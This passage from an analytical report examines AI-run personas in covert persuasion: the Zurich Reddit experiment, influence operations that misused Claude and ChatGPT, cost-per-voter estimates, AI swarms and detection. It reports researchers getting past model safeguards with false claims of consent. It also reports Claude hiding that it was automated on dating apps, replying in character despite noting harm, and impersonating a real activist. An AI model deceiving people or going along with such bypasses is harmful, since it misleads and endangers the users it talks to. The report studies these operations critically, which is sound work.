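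The human comments came from other discussions, and Jaidka and Ahmed call a comparison within the same threads a priority for future work. Length alone could explain part of the difference, because a 226-word comment has room for both an anecdote and a study.

### Whether the false identities won any deltas

The accounts cited outside sources heavily, which is one reason to doubt that their invented identities explain their success. Tan and colleagues found that arguments with links as evidence were more likely to win deltas, and facts were also the leading explanation for AI persuasion in the large British experiments. Personal stories have a weaker record on this forum, where two earlier studies summarised by Nabhani and colleagues found no strong link between telling a story and changing the poster's view.

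Comparing the success rates of AI comments that claimed an identity and those that didn't would not show whether the claim made them more persuasive, because the models wrote to suit the topic. In a hypothetical example, posters award deltas to 20 percent of replies on personal topics and 10 percent on technical ones, whatever the writer claims to be. The accounts answer 100 posts of each kind, and claim an identity in 80 of the personal discussions and 20 of the technical ones. Comments that claim an identity then earn deltas 18 percent of the time and the others 12 percent, even though the claim has no effect.

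| | Replies with an identity | Deltas | Replies without | Deltas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Technical topics | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 100 | 12 |

Replies that claim an identity succeed 18 percent of the time and replies that don't succeed 12 percent of the time, even though the identity makes no difference. An analyst could adjust for topic, but not for everything else that led a model to write "as a survivor" in one reply and not in another. The released comments also aren't labeled with which of the three conditions they belonged to.

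A better experiment would randomise the writer's stated identity. For each post, a model would write one argument, and researchers would randomly present it with no information about the writer, with a claim such as "I work at a shelter", or with a statement that an AI wrote it. The facts, tone and length would stay the same. A fourth version could attribute the same experience to someone else ("a shelter worker I read about"), which would help separate the effect of the story from the effect of claiming to have lived it. Posters would rate their agreement before reading, afterwards and some weeks later, and the analysis would include those who deleted their posts.

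Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the Zurich one. It would need about 550 posts per version to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 12 to 18 percent in a yes-or-no outcome, so two versions alone would take more than twice the 478 posts that the researchers analysed. Using ratings on a scale instead would require fewer posts.

### The ethical dispute

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calls the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen and rejects the idea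 that manipulating people without consent is low risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more worried about the forum, which may not serve its purpose if members no longer trust that they are talking to people. *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* quotes a statement that the experiment also wronged the marginalised groups the accounts pretended to belong to.

Alpert and Adams report that the researchers got around the models' safety restrictions by falsely telling the models that the forum's users had given informed consent. They also say that the ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, but that the researchers never sought approval for replies tailored to guesses about a user's race or politics.

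The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule but defended the experiment. They pointed out that members had asked for arguments against their views and that a researcher had read every comment before it was posted. They also argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so a study with consent could not show what happens when a malicious operator gives no warning. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can sometimes justify deception, but that researchers should engage with the communities they plan to study.

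Even if the researchers were right about secrecy, their argument does not justify everything they did. Hiding that an AI wrote the comments may have been necessary to test undisclosed AI persuasion, but inventing a history of rape was not, because a model can argue without claiming personal experience. Evidence about how the invented identities affected persuasion might have counted in favour of the deception, but the study produced none because the identities were not randomised.

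The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging, and gave the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university at first told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. By 30 April, the university had opened an investigation and said that the researchers would not publish. The committee promised to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before future experiments. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had also refined its automated detection (*Researchers used Reddit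 to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

A later experiment weakens the claim that research on unannounced persuasion has to use people who never agreed to take part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. They had signed up for a study without being told what it was trying to change, but they knew they were talking to software. Researchers could test a false human identity in the same way by asking volunteers to join a discussion forum after warning them that some members might not be who they claimed to be. The warning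 would make volunteers more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users, so the result would probably understate how persuasive an undisclosed persona can be.

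## Reported operations that used AI-run personas

The Zurich researchers recorded which of their accounts' comments won a delta. People who run personas for money or for a government keep such records private, so outsiders learn about these operations mostly from journalists and from AI companies that have banned the operators' accounts.

Reports of these operations tend to conflate four quantities, though an operation can have a lot of one and almost none of the next. Output is what the personas produce. Views are the number of times people, or software posing as people, open it. Genuine engagement is what real people do in response, such as replying, following or paying. Changed opinion is the difference between what people believe after encountering the persona and what they would have believed without it.

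AI companies usually rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far content spreads. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider distribution. The scale does not measure whether the content persuades anyone.

The figures in the table come from four sources. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes nine influence operations and a network of dating apps that misused Anthropic's model, Claude. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) covers two campaigns from China. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) is an investigation for the news site Semafor, and *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation.

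| Operation | Output | Evidence of an audience | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French agency's fake local newsrooms | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Little observable engagement | Anthropic |
| A Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts | Figures in the millions on the operator's own dashboard, unverified | Anthropic |
| Chinese campaigns about data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons on X | Little or no engagement with most posts | OpenAI |
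| Iranian AI agents posing as Americans | Posts, memes and comments | Nearly 80,000 followers | ChinaTechNews |
| A Chinese studio's dating apps | 4,700 personas and 2.36 million messages in two weeks | At least 25,000 people in conversation | Anthropic |
| Paid actors reading political scripts | About a dozen YouTube channels | 45 million views and 90,000 comments | Tani |

None of these figures shows whether anyone's opinion changed.

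### Invented people

The French agency, LKM Company, made each of its sites look like a local newsroom, with invented reporters and a matching X account. It used Claude to write some articles from scratch and rewrite others from real journalists' work, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. At least 250 other X accounts posted comments. The network's politics varied so much that Anthropic concluded the agency was selling influence to clients, but Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were. Engagement was poor, but Anthropic banned the agency's Claude account before the sites had built a real audience, so the result does not show what the invented reporters might have achieved with more time.

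Anthropic's first threat report, in 2025, had already described a business of this kind, which ran more than 100 political personas for paying clients. The Malaysian platform, which Anthropic links to the Istanbul company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, was about ten times that size. It profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and its accounts behaved like ordinary users for a while before they turned to politics. Its operators could set how many artificial views a politician's account should receive, and one request was for a million views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister. Artificial views make a view count an unreliable measure of audience, and a company that sells influence has good reason to show its customers large numbers.

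In Kenya, a single operator had Claude write tweets in batches of 50 and make them look like spontaneous comments. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template to promote shops. Anthropic rated the campaign Category One. It resembled a spam bot more than a trusted persona, because the tweets gave readers little reason to care who was speaking.

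The operators of the Chinese campaigns seem to have understood that weakness. They had ChatGPT edit a planning document that stressed the need for trustworthy Facebook personas with a daily life. The posts OpenAI found were cruder. Supposed Americans complained on X that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and most of the accounts drew no response. OpenAI had a stake in this, since it depends on data centres and a related network had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. But its finding that the campaigns failed is easier to believe, because a company that wanted to dramatise the threat would be unlikely to report it.

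According to the same report, the operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and drafted messages urging a former Chinese police officer living there to speak about American policy failures. A persona used this way has to persuade only one person. If it works, the public hears the opinion of a real man, who would still be a real person if the persona were later exposed.

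The operations in the New York Times investigation needed less human labour. They used hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, to open accounts, post and coordinate. Iran's accounts posed as ordinary residents of large American cities, shared memes and criticism of Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians. Their follower count is better evidence of an audience than anything in the Chinese case, but it doesn't show how many followers were real, how many followed several of the accounts, or how many already agreed with them.

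An Israeli company, IntelEye, ran thousands of accounts in the same way to reply to posts about Israel's coming election. Its co-founder told the Times this was a safety experiment and admitted the company should have informed the platforms. Meta removed most of the accounts.

Operators believe that the apparent source of a message matters. Anthropic links one operation, with about 300 influencer accounts, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. An internal document called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset". The people behind this assessment were paid to exploit the source effect, and they offered no measurements to support their opinion.

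### Invented journalists and presenters

An invented journalist can gain readers' trust by publishing in a newspaper they already know, without building a following. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed an Iranian network of seven such writers, who had placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) follows one of them, a supposed freelancer called Ervin B. Hoskins. A small Florida newspaper published his column warning Americans about the consequences of war with Iran, and similar pieces appeared on Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. The network used ChatGPT to revise the English.

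When OpenAI checked how far the campaigns in that report had spread, those that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The experiments with unknown outlets suggested that a reputation mainly gets people to start reading. If so, a campaign can gain readers faster by placing stories in an established outlet than by building a reputation of its own.

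Other operators invent an entire newsroom. The South Florida Standard had an AI-generated editor, Sofia Delgado, who had supposedly grown up in Hialeah and covered the region's politics for more than 15 years. PetaPixel's *These Reporters Working at Local Florida News Website Were Actually AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the site disappeared after an investigation exposed its staff as AI-generated. Delgado's biography included the kind of local cue that made people trust unfamiliar outlets in the experiments by Peterson, Darr and colleagues.

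Operations can also use invented reporters to approach sources. In April 2026, a "Michael Chen" emailed the advocacy group Encode for comment on a Tennessee AI bill. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* reports that no such reporter could be found at his supposed employer, The Wire by Acutus. According to Tom's Hardware, the site had published 94 largely machine-written articles since late December. If Encode's lawyer had replied, a real expert's name would have made the article more credible. Model Republic found links between the site and a consultancy that works for OpenAI's political operation, and inferred from them who was paying.

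Some invented political commentators also have a generated face and voice. In August 2026, Semafor reported on YouTube channels where AI avatars and narrators spread false stories, including one that Ford and General Motors were closing factories in California, where neither company has had any for decades. YouTube removed several of the channels. An Iranian opposition network described in Anthropic's report made a new avatar for each article it promoted. Each avatar had a Persian voice and looked like an average Iranian, and the network hid that it was artificial.

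Viewers have no time to grow attached to a face that appears once, the way they might to the virtual influencers in marketing studies. The Iranian avatars are therefore more like the one-line source labels in laboratory experiments than like creators whom people have followed for years.

### Dating apps staffed mostly by Claude

A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Claude operated about three in four of the profiles, with instructions never to reveal that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos and video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Users got a limited number of matches and messages and bought coins for more.

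The remaining profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They also used AI to write, choosing from three replies that a smaller model suggested. The studio evidently expected that text alone would not satisfy some users, so it included enough real people to prove that somebody was there.

The 2.36 million messages average about 94 for each of 25,000 users, or nearly seven a day for two weeks. That is far more contact than in any of the chat experiments, although many people may have left after one exchange while a few wrote constantly. In some of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. In a small number of cases, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character.

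Anthropic does not report how many users paid or how much they lost, so the case cannot be used to measure their trust. Payments would be an ambiguous measure even then because, as in the romance-scam trial by Gressel and colleagues, doing what a chat partner asks is not the same as believing what she says.

### Impersonated people and institutions

The network behind the Persian avatars also impersonated a real activist. Anthropic links the network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile, but could not establish how much central control there was. The operators cloned the activist's Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise that an AI was involved. More than 30 of them received the same fabricated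 news headline at the same time.

The conversations were private, so the real activist might never see what the false account wrote in his name and had less chance to deny it. It is not known whether his contacts believed the headline.

Anthropic rated this operation Category Two, the same as the French agency's little-read newsrooms. The rating reflects distribution through the movement's own media and supporting accounts, and does not account for how well the contacts knew the man they thought was writing. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI systems, and how far a persona has become part of a community. Persuasion may not have been the main harm. The operators used nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, where what they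 told the false friend could put them in danger.

Institutions are easier to impersonate than friends because readers know them only through their publications. The operation linked to the United Arab Emirates set up a front organisation that took the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published human-rights reports under that name. The operation also wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses to the war in Sudan. Anthropic says in its overview that the testimony was delivered in a live session, but says in its detailed account that it could not confirm the testimony reached its intended audience.

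Iranian state bodies used Claude in similar ways. One wrote in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson and attributed false claims to American research institutes, including RAND and Brookings. An official at another state body described the role of Iran's cultural attachés as "not to be the narrator, but the director".

The older source experiments apply more directly to this kind of borrowing than to long-running personas, because the reader only sees a claim under a respected name. They suggest that a government that its audience distrusts would gain more from hiding its own name than from adding RAND's.

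### Hired people with AI-written scripts

The YouTube channel William Reports News showed a middle-aged man at his kitchen table, talking about New York's mayor. He was an actor hired by a broker, and he read from a script that appeared to be wholly or partly written by a language model. Tani calls such hosts "ghost creators". They are synthetic personas played by real people. Researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, linked about a dozen of these channels through shared phrases, topics and music.

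Tani traced the network to Caleb Chan, whose company Virelox had advertised for hosts at $26 a video. An internal dashboard labelled the channels "anti-Dem". Chan told Semafor that Virelox was an independent publisher with more than 50 staff, took no money from campaigns or other clients, and used no AI-generated presenters. Tani believes the motive was advertising revenue. Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (2026) quotes a later post in which Chan presented the videos as exposés of "hypocritical socialists".

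One host's opinions seem to have had little to do with the persona voicing them. "Felmon" first appeared in a button-up shirt or a sweater on a channel that attacked Donald Trump. A few weeks after that channel stopped posting, he appeared in a T-shirt on a pro-Trump channel and complained about Democrats every day. Chan denies any connection with the second channel.

The network received 90,000 comments, or one for every 500 views. Riddance thinks most commenters were real, although it could not rule out a fake network too sophisticated for it to detect. According to the dashboard, the audience of a host called Victoria Foster was 85 percent American and 80 percent male, and 80 percent were over 55. Research on parasocial relationships has largely neglected older viewers like these.

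Even if every view was genuine, the hosts may have changed few minds. Tani reports that Chan noticed videos against Democrats were doing well and made more of them, so opinions the audience already held shaped the content. The figures also can't separate the host's effect from that of the headline, which often described a humiliation or a panic that wasn't in the video. An experimenter could separate them by making three versions with the same title and script, using an actor, an openly artificial presenter and a plain caption, and showing each to a random third of viewers.

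After Tani's report, YouTube closed 20 channels, including all 13 that the article had named. The stated reason was spam, not the false identities.

Hired people may know even less about their employer than William did. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operatives set up a fake institute, the Social Research Center, and recruited staff in Latin America who apparently did honest research without knowing whom it served. These employees produced much of what the institute published. They gave it credibility, while an invented person appeared to run it.

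### From reach to changed opinion

In the nine influence cases that Anthropic reported, most content drew little or no genuine engagement. Content reached the most people through outlets that already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce scripts that passed for local journalism. A radio station broadcast them daily, but nobody surveyed the listeners. Anthropic rated this operation Category Four, the highest rating it gave.

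In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it is still unclear whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Researchers have seldom tried to find out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to public information. Just over a third expressed fear that it would undermine democratic decision-making, and only nine claimed to have measured any impact.

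Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, made one of the few attempts to study the effects of AI in a real campaign, comparing a Russia-linked propaganda site before and after it adopted AI tools. The site published more afterwards, and participants in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. This is evidence that AI raised output without making the articles less persuasive. The study doesn't show how many people came across the articles outside the experiment, or what those people thought of the site's name.

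Operators' own claims of success are weaker evidence. The Russian and Iranian groups in OpenAI's October report told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. Operators have reason to exaggerate in these updates because they want to keep their funding. Even if the politician did respond, that shows only that the story got attention, and the response may well have been a rebuttal.

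### How cases come to light

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they are not typical misuse. It can often see an operation at the planning stage, but cannot follow it once the content leaves Claude. Early bans also lower the engagement figures, since they stop personas before anyone comes to trust them. A collection like this probably overstates how elaborate the average operation is and understates how much of an audience a persona can build if it is not banned.

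Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators combine several platforms and sometimes several AI models. Operators who run a downloadable model on their own computers, as in the New York Times cases, have no account for an AI company to ban. Outsiders then depend on a platform's own detection, a tip or a leak to learn about the operation. Leaked documents suggested that the Chinese company GoLaxy was using generative AI for influence work in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

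Journalists and researchers mostly find personas that make mistakes or come in large numbers. Riddance noticed the ghost creators because they repeated one another, and Encode's lawyer grew suspicious of an oddly loaded email. A single persona with a consistent history, a few hundred loyal followers and a privately run model would give investigators far fewer clues, and research on attachment suggests that this kind is also the most worrying.

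## Estimates of what many personas could achieve

None of the reported operations came with a count of changed opinions, so anyone who wants such a number has to build it from experiments. One way is to multiply four quantities:

people persuaded = people reached × share who pay attention × average effect × share of the effect that lasts

A persona reaches people when its post or message appears on their screens. They pay attention if they take in the argument. The average effect is the percentage-point rise in support for the persona's position among those who pay attention. The last factor accounts for people drifting back to their old view.

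### A campaign that reaches one million people

| Factor | Low case | High case | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Share who pay attention | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Average effect | 2 points | 20 points | 10 |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 15% | 40% | 2.7 |
| People persuaded | 30 | 16,000 | 533 |

The low figure for attention comes from an advertisement that Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) paid Meta to show for their study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. The ad offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it started a conversation and wrote at least two messages. The high figure is a guess about an established persona whose followers enjoy its posts.

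Both figures for the effect are rounded from the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues. Their covert chatbot shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 point across everyone assigned to it, or about 2 points among those who received its argument, and even that could be due to chance. One openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 points. The high figure for the last factor is roughly how much of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks in the work by Chen and colleagues. The low figure is how much remained after five to ten months in a comparison with expert persuaders, described below.

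Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factors that can vary most matter most. Raising only attention from the low case to its high value gives 600 people, raising only the effect gives 300, and raising only the share that lasts gives 80. Attention comes first partly because its high value is a guess. If the highest attention a persona could get were 10 percent, attention and effect would tie. Reach probably varies more than either, since the reported operations ranged from posts that hardly anyone opened to a YouTube network with 45 million views.

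The high case is generous because it assumes both wide attention and a large effect. In the openly persuasive chats that Velez and colleagues ran, the sentences about basic income totaled a median of 212 words, compared with 54 in the covert chats. Few people who come across a stranger's post will read 212 words of argument, and those who do may already care about the subject and be harder to persuade.

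A trusted identity could raise any of the first three factors. The label experiments were compatible with a persona losing 20 to 30 percent of its effect once people knew it was an AI, which would leave 11,200 to 12,800 of the 16,000. But if the false identity was also why people stopped to read, and attention fell from 20 to 5 percent without it, that drop alone would cut the total to 4,000.

### The cost of persuading one voter

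Campaigns already pay for attention, so personas' likely costs can be compared with those of ordinary advertising. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the first experiment, a chat and a teacher's three-minute video each immediately raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 points, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. Some of the chatbots posed as another human participant, which made no detectable difference. The margin of error excludes a change of more than about a fifth of the chatbot's immediate effect.

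Dividing the cost of each contact by the lasting effect gives a cost per persuaded voter.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, through an advert on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chat, through an advert on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid chat on the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advert that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

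Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives almost the same range, $48 to $75, for the 2026 journal version.

The chatbots' price advantage depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that the chats would keep their full experimental effect outside a survey, while the YouTube advert would keep only 1 percent of the video's. They chose the lowest of 12 experts' estimates for the advert. The median estimate was 14 percent, which would reduce the advert's cost to about $7 per voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have overstated the chatbots' effect, because people on Prolific engaged with the chatbot more than people who came from Meta.

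They also concluded that traditional methods are currently easier to scale. Recruiting from Prolific, which has about 110,000 active users in the United States, could persuade about 5,500 voters. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. Advertising the chatbot on Meta could persuade 57,000, but only if half of all American adults saw the advert and responded as readily as the first 8,253 did. That is optimistic, because the advert came from a university, which people tend to trust. Meta would persuade about 0.04 percent of the people shown an advert, and YouTube about 0.05 percent. YouTube is more practical because its viewers do not have to agree to a conversation.

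Newer models are more persuasive. According to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots running on seven leading models outperformed standard campaign adverts in two survey experiments. If a model's lasting effect doubles, the cost per voter persuaded halves, but the number of people willing to talk to it stays the same.

### Why exposure may matter more than persuasiveness

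In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin argues that researchers pay too much attention to how persuasive a message is. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An average message with a huge audience therefore usually changes more opinions than a very persuasive one with an average audience.

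The argument works only if "exposure" means reaching new people who could still be persuaded. A hundred thousand views from a persona's existing supporters would increase its exposure but change few minds.

Brendan Nyhan and three colleagues are also sceptical about exposure. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), they expect AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. They think most people will still read little political news, however much of it AI writes, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. They expect larger effects where AI helps poorly resourced groups produce content and monitor people, and where governments build their preferred narratives into AI systems. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon also doubts that AI will swing elections soon, but worries about a steady loss of trust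 in institutions, a kind of harm that the four-factor calculation leaves out.

The covert chatbot trial supports the sceptics. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and picked basic income because it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money, but the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the participants had not encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the platform. By the end, 40 percent still had not encountered it. A persona can post about politics without waiting for an opening, but its followers can scroll past.

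### Cheap audiences and long acquaintance

Personas may escape some of these limits. In the calculation by Chen and colleagues, most of the cost of a chat went on finding someone to talk to, while running the model cost about 5 cents. If a persona attracted people for free, the cost per voter would fall to $1 on the same assumptions, though an operator would also have to pay for accounts and replace those that platforms removed. If the chat kept only 1 percent of its experimental effect, as Chen and colleagues assumed for the video, the cost per voter would return to $100.

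Staying in contact for months could also help by renewing the effect before it fades. If the effect didn't fade at all, the high case would rise from 16,000 people to 40,000 and the low case from 30 to 200.

The trial by Velez and colleagues provides little support for this idea. Participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings to persuade had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose topics gave it the fewest, but their views did not change more. Weekly surveys did not clearly show the effect growing. People with the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it, so longer contact gives people more chances to notice an operator. Still, the trial tested passing remarks from software, and a supposed friend who talks about losing a job might have more influence.

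### AI swarms and false agreement

Many personas could also work together. Schroeder and colleagues call a group of AI-run accounts with lasting identities a malicious AI swarm when it pursues a shared goal with little human oversight. Such a swarm could test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked. Their main concern is synthetic consensus, which UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) describes as "the illusion that everyone agrees".

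Agreement is persuasive because it can be good evidence. In an invented example, ten people each judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If all ten agree, and neither answer was likelier to begin with, the odds that they are right are

(0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

If one operator with the same 60 percent chance of being right controls all ten accounts, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. Someone who mistakes the accounts for independent people will be far too confident, even without trusting any of them much.

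Coordinating the accounts may be the easy part. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulation with no human readers to persuade. Agents that knew only their teammates' identities shared each other's posts and settled on the same talking points, and they coordinated almost as well as agents that planned together.

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested whether seeing an AI agent accept an argument makes people more likely to accept it. They recruited 480 participants through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and had a chatbot encourage them to eat more healthily. In three of the four groups, the chatbot also tried to persuade a second AI agent, Yuu, which was doubtful at first. In two of these groups, Yuu accepted the argument in the third of five turns, and participants' acceptance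 jumped in the same turn. Among participants who had chatted with Yuu beforehand, those who saw it give in changed their intentions by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than those who saw it hold out.

People who saw Yuu agree were not significantly easier to persuade than people who never met Yuu, with or without the friendly chat. Those who saw Yuu hold out were significantly harder to persuade. In this experiment, Yuu's dissent had a larger effect than its agreement.

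Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, found a similar role for dissent. They put 127 people in group chats with three AI agents. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest and most when all three agents opposed the participant, and least when only one did. On questions of value, the differences were small and inconsistent. Movement in either direction counted as change, and some participants became more certain of their original view because the agents sounded scripted or seemed to be working together. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), opinions also shifted more when there were more agents, and participants reported pressure to conform.

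These participants talked to AI agents in a closed chat. A swarm posing as people might create stronger pressure, but on an open platform real users can disagree, and the experiments suggest that even one dissenter matters. A swarm might therefore gain more by driving critics away. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of personas could harass someone until they withdraw, while making the attack look like spontaneous public anger.

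Agents can also influence a group without arguing. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that agents with no special role changed which shared conventions the groups adopted through many small adjustments. But simple approval from strangers may do little. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards from either an apparently human account or an obvious bot. The awards did not make people post more, although recipients were more likely to write back to the apparently human account than to the bot.

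Faking agreement also reduces the number of people a campaign can reach. If a reader has to meet five personas before an opinion seems popular, a million contacts cover only 200,000 people. The five personas together must then be five times as persuasive as a single persona to have the same total effect as reaching a million people once each.

### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had strong reasons to win. Participants discussed a British policy question by text without being told whether their partner was human. The table gives the change in agreement on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

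| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

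Speed and length seem to explain most of the AI systems' lead in changing attitudes. The systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the systems to roughly human length and speed, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

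The AI's lead would probably shrink or disappear in most places where people choose what to read. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. In a social media feed, few people will read 294 words from a stranger, and a persona that sends them within a second will not pass for human. Limiting the speed and length of the AI's replies made it seem more human but 4.2 points less persuasive, so a persona may have to give up much of its advantage to pass for human. Forums such as r/ChangeMyView are an exception, because people go there to read long arguments.

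Even with its full advantage, AI was only about one and a half times as persuasive as the debaters were before coaching, so a human who held the attention of one and a half times as many people would have matched it. After five to ten months, AI led human persuaders by 1.5 points.

An AI system that only equals a champion debater could still be useful to an operator, who can run thousands of conversations at once for a few cents each, while the canvassers cost £140 an hour. But all the persuaders were strangers to the people they wrote to, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom an audience already knows and trusts. Such trust could protect a local doctor's influence against a newly created persona, but it could equally protect the influence of a persona that had spent a year earning it.

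## Detecting AI-operated personas

Most of the personas that investigators have exposed belonged to a group, and investigators identified them by their resemblance to one another. *Stolen Faces* (Bridgman, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such group in enough detail to show how they are detected. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, 257 TikTok accounts and 36 Instagram accounts posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million plays. The network took footage of real creators, gave them AI voices and redrew their lips so that they appeared to read scripts, which were often written by AI. Videos about Canada's trade war with the United States drew most of the views. The most-played story, about a "48-hour ultimatum" from Donald Trump, was invented.

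This is impersonation, but an account such as "Raven" did not use the name of the woman whose face it took. Viewers who had never seen her would have thought they were watching a stranger. On TikTok, the network had about 30,500 followers registered in Canada and the United States but roughly 18 million plays, so most viewers probably found the videos through the platform's recommendations.

### How the investigators linked 293 accounts

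The investigators traced the same video format, titles, captions and typos from one account to the next. Typos are useful because few people make the same one independently. Suppose that one in 500 people who post about tariffs would misspell a certain name in a certain way. Two accounts that share the mistake prove little, since thousands of people post about tariffs. If two accounts share three such mistakes, and the mistakes are unrelated, the chance of a coincidence is

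(1/500)³ = 1 in 125 million

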